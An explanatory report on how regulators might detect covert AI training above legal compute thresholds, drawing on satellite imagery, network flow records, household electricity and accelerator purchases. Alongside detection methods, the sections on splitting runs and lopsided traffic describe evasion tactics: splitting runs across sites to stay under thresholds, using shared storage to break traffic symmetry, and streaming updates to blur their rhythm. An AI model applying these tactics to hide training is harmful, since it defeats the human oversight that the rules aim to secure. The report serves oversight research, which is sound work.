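# Secondary signals of covert AI training: network traffic, household electricity and bulk accelerator purchases

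## Covert training and the case for indirect evidence

To train an AI model, computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. A training run is the whole process, from the first batch of data to the finished model. In a large run, thousands of accelerators (chips for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100) share the work. Each machine processes its own portion of the data and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows which way to change each parameter. The machines then add up their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, update the model and start on the next batch. They repeat this cycle for weeks or months.

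Some governments already attach legal duties to training runs above a certain size, and several researchers and legislators want developers to ask permission first. Both kinds of rule give some developers a reason to train in secret. Covert training means training a model above a legal threshold without the required licence or report, while hiding the site or purpose from the regulator. A regulator that knows the site's address can demand logs or send inspectors. Finding the address is harder, and the regulator may have to rely on records that electricity companies, network operators and chip sellers keep for their own reasons.

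### Why rules count operations

Rules usually measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps that all the chips perform for it. FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a chip or site performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed.

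Compute thresholds appeal to legislators mostly for practical reasons. Nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet, but a developer can estimate a run's FLOP in advance and an auditor can check the figure afterwards. More computation also tends to produce more capable models. Runs near the frontier cost millions of dollars and need specialised hardware, so a threshold spares universities and small firms. Training compute is still only a proxy for risk, and the article recommends using it as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The article also cites research finding that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling the computing budget every nine months. If that pace held, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,000 in two and a half years, and the chips would be harder to find.

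There is no agreed way to count training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase on general data. The EU's AI Act counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A model can therefore exceed a compute threshold under the Act even if its published estimate is below that threshold.

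### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The company that offers such a model in Europe must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. According to the lawyer Tam in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, it has required large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and notify the authorities of critical incidents. A similar law in New York, the RAISE Act, will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will add a yearly independent audit from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

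None of this requires a developer to ask permission before training. As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the United States requires a licence to train an AI model of any size. Other countries probably don't either, though this is harder to confirm because such a rule could be part of a security or telecommunications law.

The nearest thing to a training licence in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the trigger for the pause at 10^25 operations. Press accounts differ on what would follow the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils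 bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions federal approval before deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would also need authorisation to develop the models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, likewise describes a permit to work on advanced AI at all, with a threshold that the regulator could move.

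The bill is still in committee and lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats will control both chambers, but under a president who has resisted federal oversight of AI. Rival proposals concentrate on testing and release. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft relies on safety tests, outside evaluators and a federal judge who could halt a model in extreme cases.

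Proposals for international agreements go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds a compute threshold in four. Two of the four, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, would require licences for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^27. They would also require licences based on computing speed, starting at 10^17 FLOP/s in Miotti's plan and 10^18 in Aguirre's. An H100 peaks at around 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format common in training, so those speeds correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 chips.

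The strictest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to postpone superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely. The draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards, enforced partly through inspections. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and they consider a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. The ban would have covered well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by their figures took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

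Nobody has yet adopted the rules that "unlicensed" training would break. The closest current equivalent is a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, offers it in Europe and never notifies the European Commission. The match is imperfect because the European duties apply to putting a model on the market, so a developer who trains one for its own secret use may not have to notify the Commission.

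### The size of a 10^24 run

To estimate how much hardware someone would have to hide, we can start with 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold at which any of these drafts prohibits training outright. We assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, because chips are idle part of the time while waiting for data and for each other.

10^24 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or about 690,000 chip-hours

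690,000 chip-hours ÷ (90 days × 24 hours) = about 320 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt each. H100-equivalents express any mix of accelerators as the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. At that rate, the hidden run would draw about 320 kilowatts continuously for three months and use some 690 megawatt-hours in total. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) equates 100 MW with the supply of around 80,000 households, so the run would need as much power as about 250 homes. A 12-metre container can hold 100 H100-equivalents, so the hardware would fit in three or four containers.

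The same arithmetic gives the hardware behind each of the other thresholds.

| Total operations | H100s for 90 days | Power | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | 3 kW | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring begin |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.32 MW | MIRI draft: ban begins |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | EU AI Act, in force; licensing begins in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | California's SB 53, in force |
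| 10^27 | 320,000 | 320 MW | Ban begins in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals |

A developer who trains for a year instead of 90 days needs a quarter as many chips, or about 80 H100s for 10^24 FLOP and just under 8,000 for 10^26. A limit on computing speed partly closes this loophole, because it restricts the size of the cluster regardless of how long the run takes.

### Where detection gives out

Large data centres are easy to find because they have to get rid of heat. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 MW of heat, and at that scale operators install arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building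 with a row of towers stands out in satellite images.

A site with 1,000 chips needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have, so its cooling equipment no longer stands out. At 100 chips the outdoor equipment is a packaged air-conditioning unit of the kind that serves 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if the owner makes no effort to hide, sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and that detection degrades sharply below that size.

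Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number has a thin basis. It rests on one open-source experiment, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to find data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, but the sample included only four of these, between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may detect more than an independent researcher, but an owner who tries to hide a data centre may also make it harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

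A site at the detection limit, with ten thousand H100s, can produce about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. California's threshold in the table is higher, so such a site would need longer to reach it. The European threshold and those in both licensing proposals and the MIRI draft are all lower, so a single site could break any of those rules and still be too small for satellites to pick out reliably.

Counting data centres or chips does not solve the problem of detecting covert training. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for a determined agency to check. Above 0.1 MW the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and a load of that size also resembles those of millions of ordinary commercial electricity customers. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.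 Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still be far more than the 320 chips needed for a 10^24 FLOP training run.

### Splitting a run between sites

A developer does not have to put even those 320 chips in one place. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training from decentralised training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Decentralised training has no central coordinator, and volunteers or paid contributors connect their machines over the ordinary internet. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. When Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, however, no project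 was fully decentralised, and these models scored below others of similar size.

Both arrangements depend on low-communication training, in which machines train separately for many steps and exchange updates only occasionally. Such methods often cut communication by a factor of as much as 500. They don't reduce the computation, so training still takes 320 chips, but the chips can be spread across more places.

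Distributed training is the more worrying form for covert work. A project that invites strangers to contribute is hard to keep secret, and the difficulty for regulators is deciding whom to license. A single organisation with twenty rented rooms can hide its work more easily. It can also split a workload into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold, a tactic called structuring that money launderers use with bank deposits. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay published shortly after California's governor vetoed an earlier AI bill in 2024, anticipated this tactic, though it uses "decentralized" for what Kryś and colleagues call distributed. If data centres must check the identity only of customers above a certain amount of computation, the rule itself shows developers how to evade it, by dividing the run into three or four pieces and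 staying under the limit at each facility.

The MIRI draft sets a far stricter monitoring limit of 16 H100s, but splitting a run across sites to avoid monitoring still works on paper. Twenty sites with 16 chips each make up the 10^24 run, and each site draws 16 kilowatts, about what a dozen average households use. Nobody has publicly shown that such an arrangement can train a serious model without a heavy loss of efficiency. However, large companies have a strong incentive to develop better methods, because they want to pool data centres that cannot expand on local grid power.

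### What a weak signal is worth

Satellites will not find those twenty rooms, so detection has to rely on secondary signals. These are indirect traces of training that also have common innocent causes, unlike direct evidence such as logs or an inspection. Four terms are enough to describe how good such a signal is, and they can be explained with the example of a damp ceiling.

Suppose that in a city of identical flats, 1 in 100 has a leaking pipe. This is the base rate, or how common the thing one is looking for is before one has seen any sign of it. A leak causes a damp patch on the ceiling below in 80% of cases (the hit rate), and condensation causes the same patch under 8% of the flats without a leak (the false-alarm rate). The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the likelihood ratio, here 10, the factor by which a patch multiplies the odds of a leak. The odds are 1 to 99 before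 a patch is seen and 10 to 99 afterward, which is a probability of about 9%.

A plumber who infers a leak from a patch is wrong about ten times out of eleven, even though patches are ten times as common with a leak as without one, because few flats have leaks. In 1,000 flats, 8 of the 10 with leaks have a patch, but so do about 79 of the 990 without. Covert training is presumably far rarer than leaking pipes. If 1 site in 10,000 were engaged in it, a signal with the same likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability to only about 1 in 1,000. A second signal is useful because its likelihood ratio can multiply the first if the two are independent enough.

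Indirect evidence of covert training might come from records of network traffic, household electricity use or bulk accelerator purchases. Machines that train one model at separate sites have to exchange updates, and internet providers and cloud companies can see the traffic. Their flow records show which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and network addresses might expose a run split between cloud providers, but they expect this to be difficult unless the providers share information with one another.

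If some of the machines are in a house, the household's electricity use jumps and stays high until the run ends. The electricity company holds that record, typically as interval-meter readings taken every 15 to 60 minutes, and a regulator cannot monitor consumption without the company's cooperation. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis, so their detection limit does not cover the equipment one would most expect to find in a home.

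Covert training also requires someone to obtain the chips. Manufacturers and resellers know what they sold and to whom, banks see the payments, and customs offices see what crosses a border. A cluster of bulk purchases can therefore show up in several places before the run starts, when there is no training traffic to log and electricity use is still normal.

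## How all-reduce shapes network traffic

How machines exchange updates during a training run determines what their network traffic looks like. In data-parallel training, the most common arrangement, every machine holds a full copy of the model. The copies start out identical but would diverge if each machine applied only its own gradient. All-reduce prevents this by giving every machine the same summed gradient, so they all make the same change.

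A gradient contains one number per parameter, so its size depends only on the model and the bytes per number. A larger batch increases the time between exchanges but doesn't change the volume of each exchange.

### Ring all-reduce step by step

Ring all-reduce adds up the gradients from all the machines and gives each machine the total. It does this without a central machine, whose connection would have to carry everyone's traffic. Each of the N machines cuts its gradients into N chunks and sends data only to the next machine in a ring.

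The procedure has two phases. In the first, reduce-scatter, every machine passes a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values for that chunk and passes the sum on in the next round. After N − 1 rounds, each machine holds the finished total for one chunk. In the second, all-gather, the machines pass these totals round the ring for another N − 1 rounds until every machine has all of them.

For example, with three machines and a gradient of three numbers, each chunk is a single number. Machine A has computed (1, 2, 3), B has (4, 5, 6) and C has (7, 8, 9). All three should end up with the sum, (12, 15, 18).

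| Round | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reduce-scatter) | first number: 1 | second number: 5 | third number: 9 |
| 2 (reduce-scatter) | third number: 12 | first number: 5 | second number: 13 |
| 3 (all-gather) | second total: 15 | third total: 18 | first total: 12 |
| 4 (all-gather) | first total: 12 | second total: 15 | third total: 18 |

In round 1, A sends 1 to B. B adds its own 4 and sends 5 to C in round 2. C adds its 7 to get the first total, 12. By then A has the second total and B the third, and the last two rounds only distribute the three totals.

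The volume follows from counting rounds. Each machine sends one chunk per round, a chunk is 1/N of the gradient, and there are 2(N − 1) rounds. If S is the size of the gradient, then:

data sent per machine = 2(N − 1) × S/N = 2(N − 1)/N × S

Each machine also receives one chunk per round, so it receives as much as it sends. This makes ring all-reduce traffic symmetric, and it is rhythmic because the same exchange repeats at every synchronisation. The factor in front of S is 1 for two machines, 1.5 for four and 1.75 for eight, and it never quite reaches 2, so adding machines hardly changes how much each one sends. *SCAPE* (2026), a paper on compressing this traffic, uses the same formula to estimate how long an exchange takes.

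### The pattern in captured packets

For *Distributed AI fabrics*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Camilli recorded every packet while training a small language model on several emulated machines. The model's gradient was 328 MB. With two machines, each sent a median of 328 MB per step, and the medians for the two directions differed by only a few kilobytes. With four machines, each sent 492 MB, 1.5 times the gradient, as the formula predicts. With two machines, a step typically lasted 20 seconds and included a burst of traffic lasting about four seconds, with almost no traffic between bursts.

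The symmetry holds for each machine's total traffic but not necessarily for each pair of machines. In the ring of four, every machine sent to one neighbour and received from the other. Most links carried about 5,900 MB in one direction and 3 MB, mainly acknowledgements that data had arrived, in the other, so traffic between a single pair of addresses would have looked like a one-way transfer. Some versions of the algorithm send half the data each way round the ring, which also balances the traffic between each pair.

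The start of a run also makes traffic uneven, because one machine first sends the whole model to the others. In Camilli's two-machine test, this made the first machine's total 6% larger than the second's, but the test lasted only 25 steps. Over thousands of steps, the percentage difference would become negligible.

Camilli then slowed one link in the ring of four to 50 Mbit/s. The traffic volume stayed the same, but a typical exchange took 88 seconds instead of 20 because all the machines had to wait for the slowest link. The emulated machines shared one server, so these timings are a poor guide to real internet connections. The byte counts should still carry over because they follow from the algorithm.

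### Why home connections cannot keep up

Suppose eight machines, one in each of eight houses, train a model with 10 billion parameters, and each gradient value takes 2 bytes. Each house has a connection that can send 100 Mbit/s and receive 100 Mbit/s at the same time.

10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 GB per gradient

2 × (8 − 1)/8 × 20 GB = 35 GB sent and 35 GB received per machine

35 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 100 Mbit/s = 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes

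The fastest links between machines in a data centre carry 3.2 Tbit/s and would move the same data in under a tenth of a second.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of this size that took about 23 seconds of computing per step on machines with eight H100s each. If such machines had to synchronise over home connections after every step, they would wait 47 minutes each time. INTELLECT-1 needed roughly 93,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would have taken more than eight years.

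Larger models make this worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s and calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way. Spreading a run across houses therefore requires synchronising less often, sending less data each time, or both.

### Low-communication training

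The best-known way to synchronise less often is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. All machines start from the same parameters. Each machine trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, up to about 500, without contacting the others. It then calculates the difference between its current parameters and the starting ones. The machines average these differences, usually by all-reduce, and use the average to update the shared parameters from which the next round of training starts.

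The differences take up as much space as an ordinary gradient, so each exchange is as large as before, but with 500 local steps there are 500 times fewer exchanges. If the machines use ring all-reduce for the averaging, the traffic remains symmetrical, but the exchanges occur minutes or hours apart instead of seconds.

Exchanging updates less often makes training less efficient, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average is less useful than a gradient computed in step. Epoch AI reports only a small loss in performance from using 500 local steps, but the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5, and a naive extrapolation to 10,000 machines gives a factor of 6. The same extrapolation gives a factor of about 1.8 for twenty sites. A run of 10^24 FLOP across twenty rented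 rooms would then produce a model about as good as one trained with 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP in a single place. That loss is probably not enough to deter someone with a strong reason to hide.

Developers also compress what they send. Quantisation stores each number less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32, which cuts the volume to a quarter. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Each machine can keep the numbers it left out and add them to a later update, so small changes are eventually sent.

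In a variant called Streaming DiLoCo, machines synchronise one part of the model at a time and continue computing while the data travels. Epoch AI estimates that this method, combined with 4-bit numbers, reduces the bandwidth requirement by a factor of 100. Streaming should also make the traffic's rhythm harder to see, because several smaller transfers replace one large burst and the pauses between them shrink.

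### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1 over 42 days in late 2024, using up to 14 machines at a time, each with eight H100s, on three continents. The machines ran 100 local steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then averaged their updates by ring all-reduce in 8-bit numbers. Communicating less often and using 8-bit numbers together cut traffic by a factor of 400 compared with exchanging 32-bit gradients at every step.

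With 14 machines, the formula implies that each machine sends 18.6 GB and receives the same amount at each exchange. Jaghouar and colleagues report a median exchange time of 103 seconds when all machines were in the United States, 382 seconds with Europe included and 469 seconds for the full global group. The global run therefore had a cycle of about 46 minutes, and the machines computed for 83% of that time. The cycle length varied because some global exchanges took up to twice the median time.

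Besides these exchanges, every machine sent a short signal to a coordinating server every two seconds to show it was still running. A machine that joined partway through had to download the current state of the model from another participant, which took 30 to 60 minutes. These one-way transfers happened only every few days, so they would barely affect the traffic totals of a participant that stayed for weeks.

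*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run with a larger model and heavier compression. The model had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards through a blockchain. Each round used updates from at most 20 participants, each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes (30 local steps) and then spent an average of 70 seconds on everything else, so they were computing 94.5% of the time.

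The compression method, SparseLoCo, divides each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes up 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position. A block that would fill 131,072 bits at full precision shrinks to 896 bits, which is 146 times smaller. The compressed update for the whole model is about 2 GB.

The reported timings do not quite fit this size. Lidin and colleagues assume upload speeds of 110 Mbit/s and download speeds of 500 Mbit/s. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB would take more than two minutes, and downloading the updates of the 19 other participants would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds would be roughly right if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. The run may therefore have needed much faster connections than most homes have, so the 94.5% figure does not show that 20 ordinary houses could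 do the same.

Covenant-72B is still the closest public test of a run split between twenty small sites. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so eight of them provide roughly as much computing power as a room with 16 H100s. The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is a modest standard. But INTELLECT-1 scored only 32.7% on the same test, and Covenant-72B makes it harder to doubt that such an arrangement can train a useful model at all.

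### How large the open runs have become

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousand times less than frontier runs. Their compute had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that such projects will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

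By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for Covenant-72B. Lidin and colleagues called it the largest run of its kind in March 2026. It used almost 50 times the compute at which the MIRI draft would require approval, and a run twice as large would come close to the draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 20 times what Covenant-72B used.

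These public projects have released working methods, and in several cases software, that a covert developer could use without inventing anything. Because the projects announce their results, they provide little evidence of how many people train in secret.

### When a machine receives more than it sends

Covenant-72B produced very different traffic from INTELLECT-1. Its participants exchanged updates through online storage run by Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, rather than sending them to each other. In each round, a participant uploaded one compressed update and downloaded the updates selected for that round. With 20 contributors, a participant sent about 2 GB and received about 37 GB.

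The table gives the volumes for one participant, calculated from the published designs.

| Arrangement | Sent per exchange | Received per exchange | Time between exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machines, 10 billion parameters, ring all-reduce at every step | 35 GB | 35 GB | one training step |
| INTELLECT-1, 14 machines worldwide | 19 GB | 19 GB | about 46 minutes |
| Covenant-72B, 20 contributors | 2 GB | 37 GB | about 21 minutes |

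The storage service causes this imbalance. Every participant in Covenant-72B needs every other participant's update, so the exchange is an all-gather without a preceding reduce-scatter. Each participant uploads its 2 GB update once, and Cloudflare makes the copies for the others. If the participants sent their updates directly to each other, each would upload the same 2 GB 19 times, and upload and download totals would balance again.

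The same training method can produce either pattern. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), the paper that introduced SparseLoCo, notes that the method also works with ring all-reduce. A developer who wanted to avoid symmetrical traffic could therefore switch to shared storage and keep the rest of the training procedure. The traffic would keep its rhythm because participants would still have to wait for each other's updates before starting the next round.

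Reinforcement learning can produce even more lopsided traffic. In this training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful ones more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters trained this way across an open global network. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and those generating the attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a copy of the model is 64 GB, whereas the attempts are mostly text. A machine that only generates attempts would therefore download large files from time to time and send back very little.

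Other designs keep the symmetry but lose the clear rhythm. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) describes how the company Pluralis trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, some with connections as slow as 80 Mbit/s. A consumer card has too little memory for such a model, so each one held only a few of its layers. Intermediate results travelled from one group of layers to the next and back for every batch, which produces frequent small transfers. Cards that held the same layers also averaged their gradients by all-reduce, but participants dropped out so often that some exchanged data with only 10% of their peers. By Pluralis's account, the run that most resembled training in ordinary homes had the least regular exchanges.

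### Training compared with inference

Someone who finds a building full of accelerators needs to know whether the machines are training a model or running a finished one for users (inference). Training involves much more communication between machines. During inference, each machine or small group holds a complete model and answers its own requests, so it has no gradients to share with the rest.

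In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a study supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) connected two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each and recorded the traffic between them. Training averaged about 1 GB per second, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kB per second averaged by inference. Generating images produced more traffic than generating text, peaking at around 700 kB per second, but still far less than training. The main exception was loading a model onto the machines, which caused a large, brief transfer in one direction.

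They also tested DiLoCo as a way to evade detection, with 500 local steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the remaining exchanges appeared as regular spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second, which an alarm set at 1 MB per second still detected easily. Their monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it averaged the many short bursts of ordinary training into a flat line, while DiLoCo's exchanges were far enough apart to show up as separate spikes.

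This supports the idea that training leaves a recognisable pattern, but the conditions were favourable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used only four chips and small models. They did not test reinforcement learning, methods that train only a small fraction of the parameters, or other uses of accelerators that may involve heavy communication, such as weather simulation. Most importantly, they measured traffic inside a cluster with the operator's cooperation, whereas an internet provider sees only the traffic that leaves the building.

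A covert training run at a single site could produce less external traffic than an ordinary chatbot service. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) is an expired working draft by Huawei engineers for the body that sets internet standards. It points out that training within one data centre need not use the internet, while inference for the public must, because the users are elsewhere. All-reduce traffic becomes visible from outside only when the developer splits the run between sites.

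## What a network observer can detect

An internet provider has only its flow records, so even when a developer splits a run between sites, the provider can learn far less about it than someone with access to the machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that recognised all-gather and reduce-scatter traffic while models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters were training, but its readings came from the links between chips inside a server.

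### What flow records contain

A router makes a flow record by grouping packets that have the same sender, receiver, protocol and port numbers (which distinguish the programs using a connection). The record contains the times of the first and last packets and the total number of packets and bytes. During a long transfer, the router usually closes the record every few minutes and opens a new one, so the provider can track the volume minute by minute at best.

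Busy routers often count only a sample of packets, for instance 1 in 1,000, but this still gives a close estimate of the volume of training traffic. A 19 GB exchange, the size in INTELLECT-1's global run, takes about 13 million packets. The router would count about 13,000 of them, and the estimated volume would typically be off by around 1%.

Network operators keep flow records mainly to plan capacity and notice attacks, and cloud companies also offer them to customers as logs. Retention periods vary. The records are bulky, so an operator may delete them after days or weeks unless the law requires otherwise. In Britain, for example, the government can order providers to keep communications data for up to 12 months. Two weeks of records would still cover more than 400 exchanges at INTELLECT-1's pace, which is plenty if the run is still going. But if a regulator first hears of a run months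 after it ended, the records may already have been deleted.

Encryption doesn't affect these records, because they never include the content of the traffic. The devices in a home usually share one public address, so a record can be traced to a subscriber's line but not to a particular machine.

### Three tests for training traffic

A detector could apply three tests to these records. The ratio test divides the bytes a line sends by the bytes it receives. With ring all-reduce the result is close to 1, because every machine passes on as much as it takes in. Ordinary homes are far from that. According to OpenVault (2026), a company that analyses broadband use, the average American cable household downloaded 652.8 GB a month in the second quarter of 2026 and uploaded 58.2 GB, a ratio of about 0.09. A participant in INTELLECT-1's global run, with a cycle of 46 minutes, would have sent much more:

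18.6 GB × (1,440 ÷ 46) exchanges a day × 30 days ≈ 17,500 GB a month

That is 300 times the household's upload, and the participant would have received the same amount. A family's normal streaming would barely change the ratio.

The ratio test fails on Covenant-72B, whose participants received about 18 times as much data as they sent, an even more lopsided ratio than the average household's. The total volume, which the observer can read from the same records, would still stand out at around 75 TB of downloads a month. Only 0.23% of OpenVault's cable subscribers use more than 5 TB a month, counting both uploads and downloads.

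The regularity test checks whether bursts return at a steady interval. The observer can divide a day into five-minute slots, add up the bytes in each, and compare the series with a time-shifted copy of itself. If the two match well at a shift of about 46 minutes, the traffic repeats about every 46 minutes. Ordinary all-reduce repeats within seconds, so five-minute slots would merge its bursts into a steady stream. The test therefore works best on low-communication training, which is the kind that is practical over the internet.

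How regular the traffic looks also depends on the model. *FLARE* (2025) examined federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and a server combines their updates. It split wireless traffic into windows of 250 to 300 seconds and found sparse bursts for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and more periodic traffic for recurrent networks, which process sequences.

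The coincidence test compares the timing of bursts on different lines. Participants in a synchronous run wait for one another, so their bursts coincide even when one of them causes a delay. An innocent line may upload on a strict schedule, but its delays should not match those of a house in another city. This makes coincidence the most informative of the three tests, and it can work even when the intervals are irregular.

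Suppose the observer compares one suspicious line with a million others, each busy 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. About 100,000 of the others will be busy during the suspicious line's first burst. After six bursts, about one line will have matched every time by chance. After twelve, the chance that any unrelated line has matched them all is about 1 in a million. At one exchange every 46 minutes, twelve bursts take just over nine hours.

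This calculation is too optimistic because traffic on real lines is not independent. Thousands of households watch the same football match, and many backup programs start at the same hour. A 46-minute cycle still helps distinguish training from scheduled jobs, because its bursts start at different minutes past the hour. A burst at 1:00 is followed by others at 1:46, 2:32 and 3:18.

The records are difficult to get. An internet provider can compare two lines only if both belong to its customers. In a ring, the record for one line shows the addresses of its two neighbours, and the observer would have to ask the neighbours' providers for their records to trace the ring further. When participants exchange updates through a storage service, as in Covenant-72B, the record shows only the service's address.

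Matching records from different networks is technically feasible. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes an open-source intrusion detection system that gives network flows common identifiers so that separate installations can recognise the same flow. The paper also notes that pooling flow records across institutions raises issues under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

### Innocent traffic with the same pattern

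Several everyday uses pass one or more of these tests.

| Traffic | Sent and received about equal? | Regular bursts? | Several lines at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud backup | Rarely, since it is mostly upload, though it can offset a household's downloads | Often, for example every night | Yes, when many programs start at the same hour |
| File sharing | Often | Seldom, because transfers run for long periods | Yes, among people sharing the same file |
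| Video calls | Yes | Yes, for recurring meetings | Yes, but at low volume |
| Two-way storage replication | Yes | Yes | Yes, between a company's own sites |

Video calls are easy to exclude by volume. They use a few megabits per second, whereas an INTELLECT-1 participant in the global run averaged more than 300 Mbit/s during an exchange. Storage replication, in which a company keeps copies of its data synchronized across two or more sites, is much harder to exclude. It can involve large transfers, and the sites may exchange changes every few minutes for years. A detector could exclude known companies with known data centres, but a covert developer may look like an ordinary company with two offices.

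Household uploads are also growing faster than downloads. OpenVault reports that cable subscribers downloaded 16.6 times as much as they uploaded in 2019 and 11.2 times as much in 2026. Uploads grew by 19.2% in the latest year, which the company attributes to cloud-synced devices, security cameras and AI-assisted work. Telecompaper's *Global Q3 uploads reach over 59.4 GB per subscriber* puts uploads per subscriber at 59.4 GB in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 GB a year earlier.

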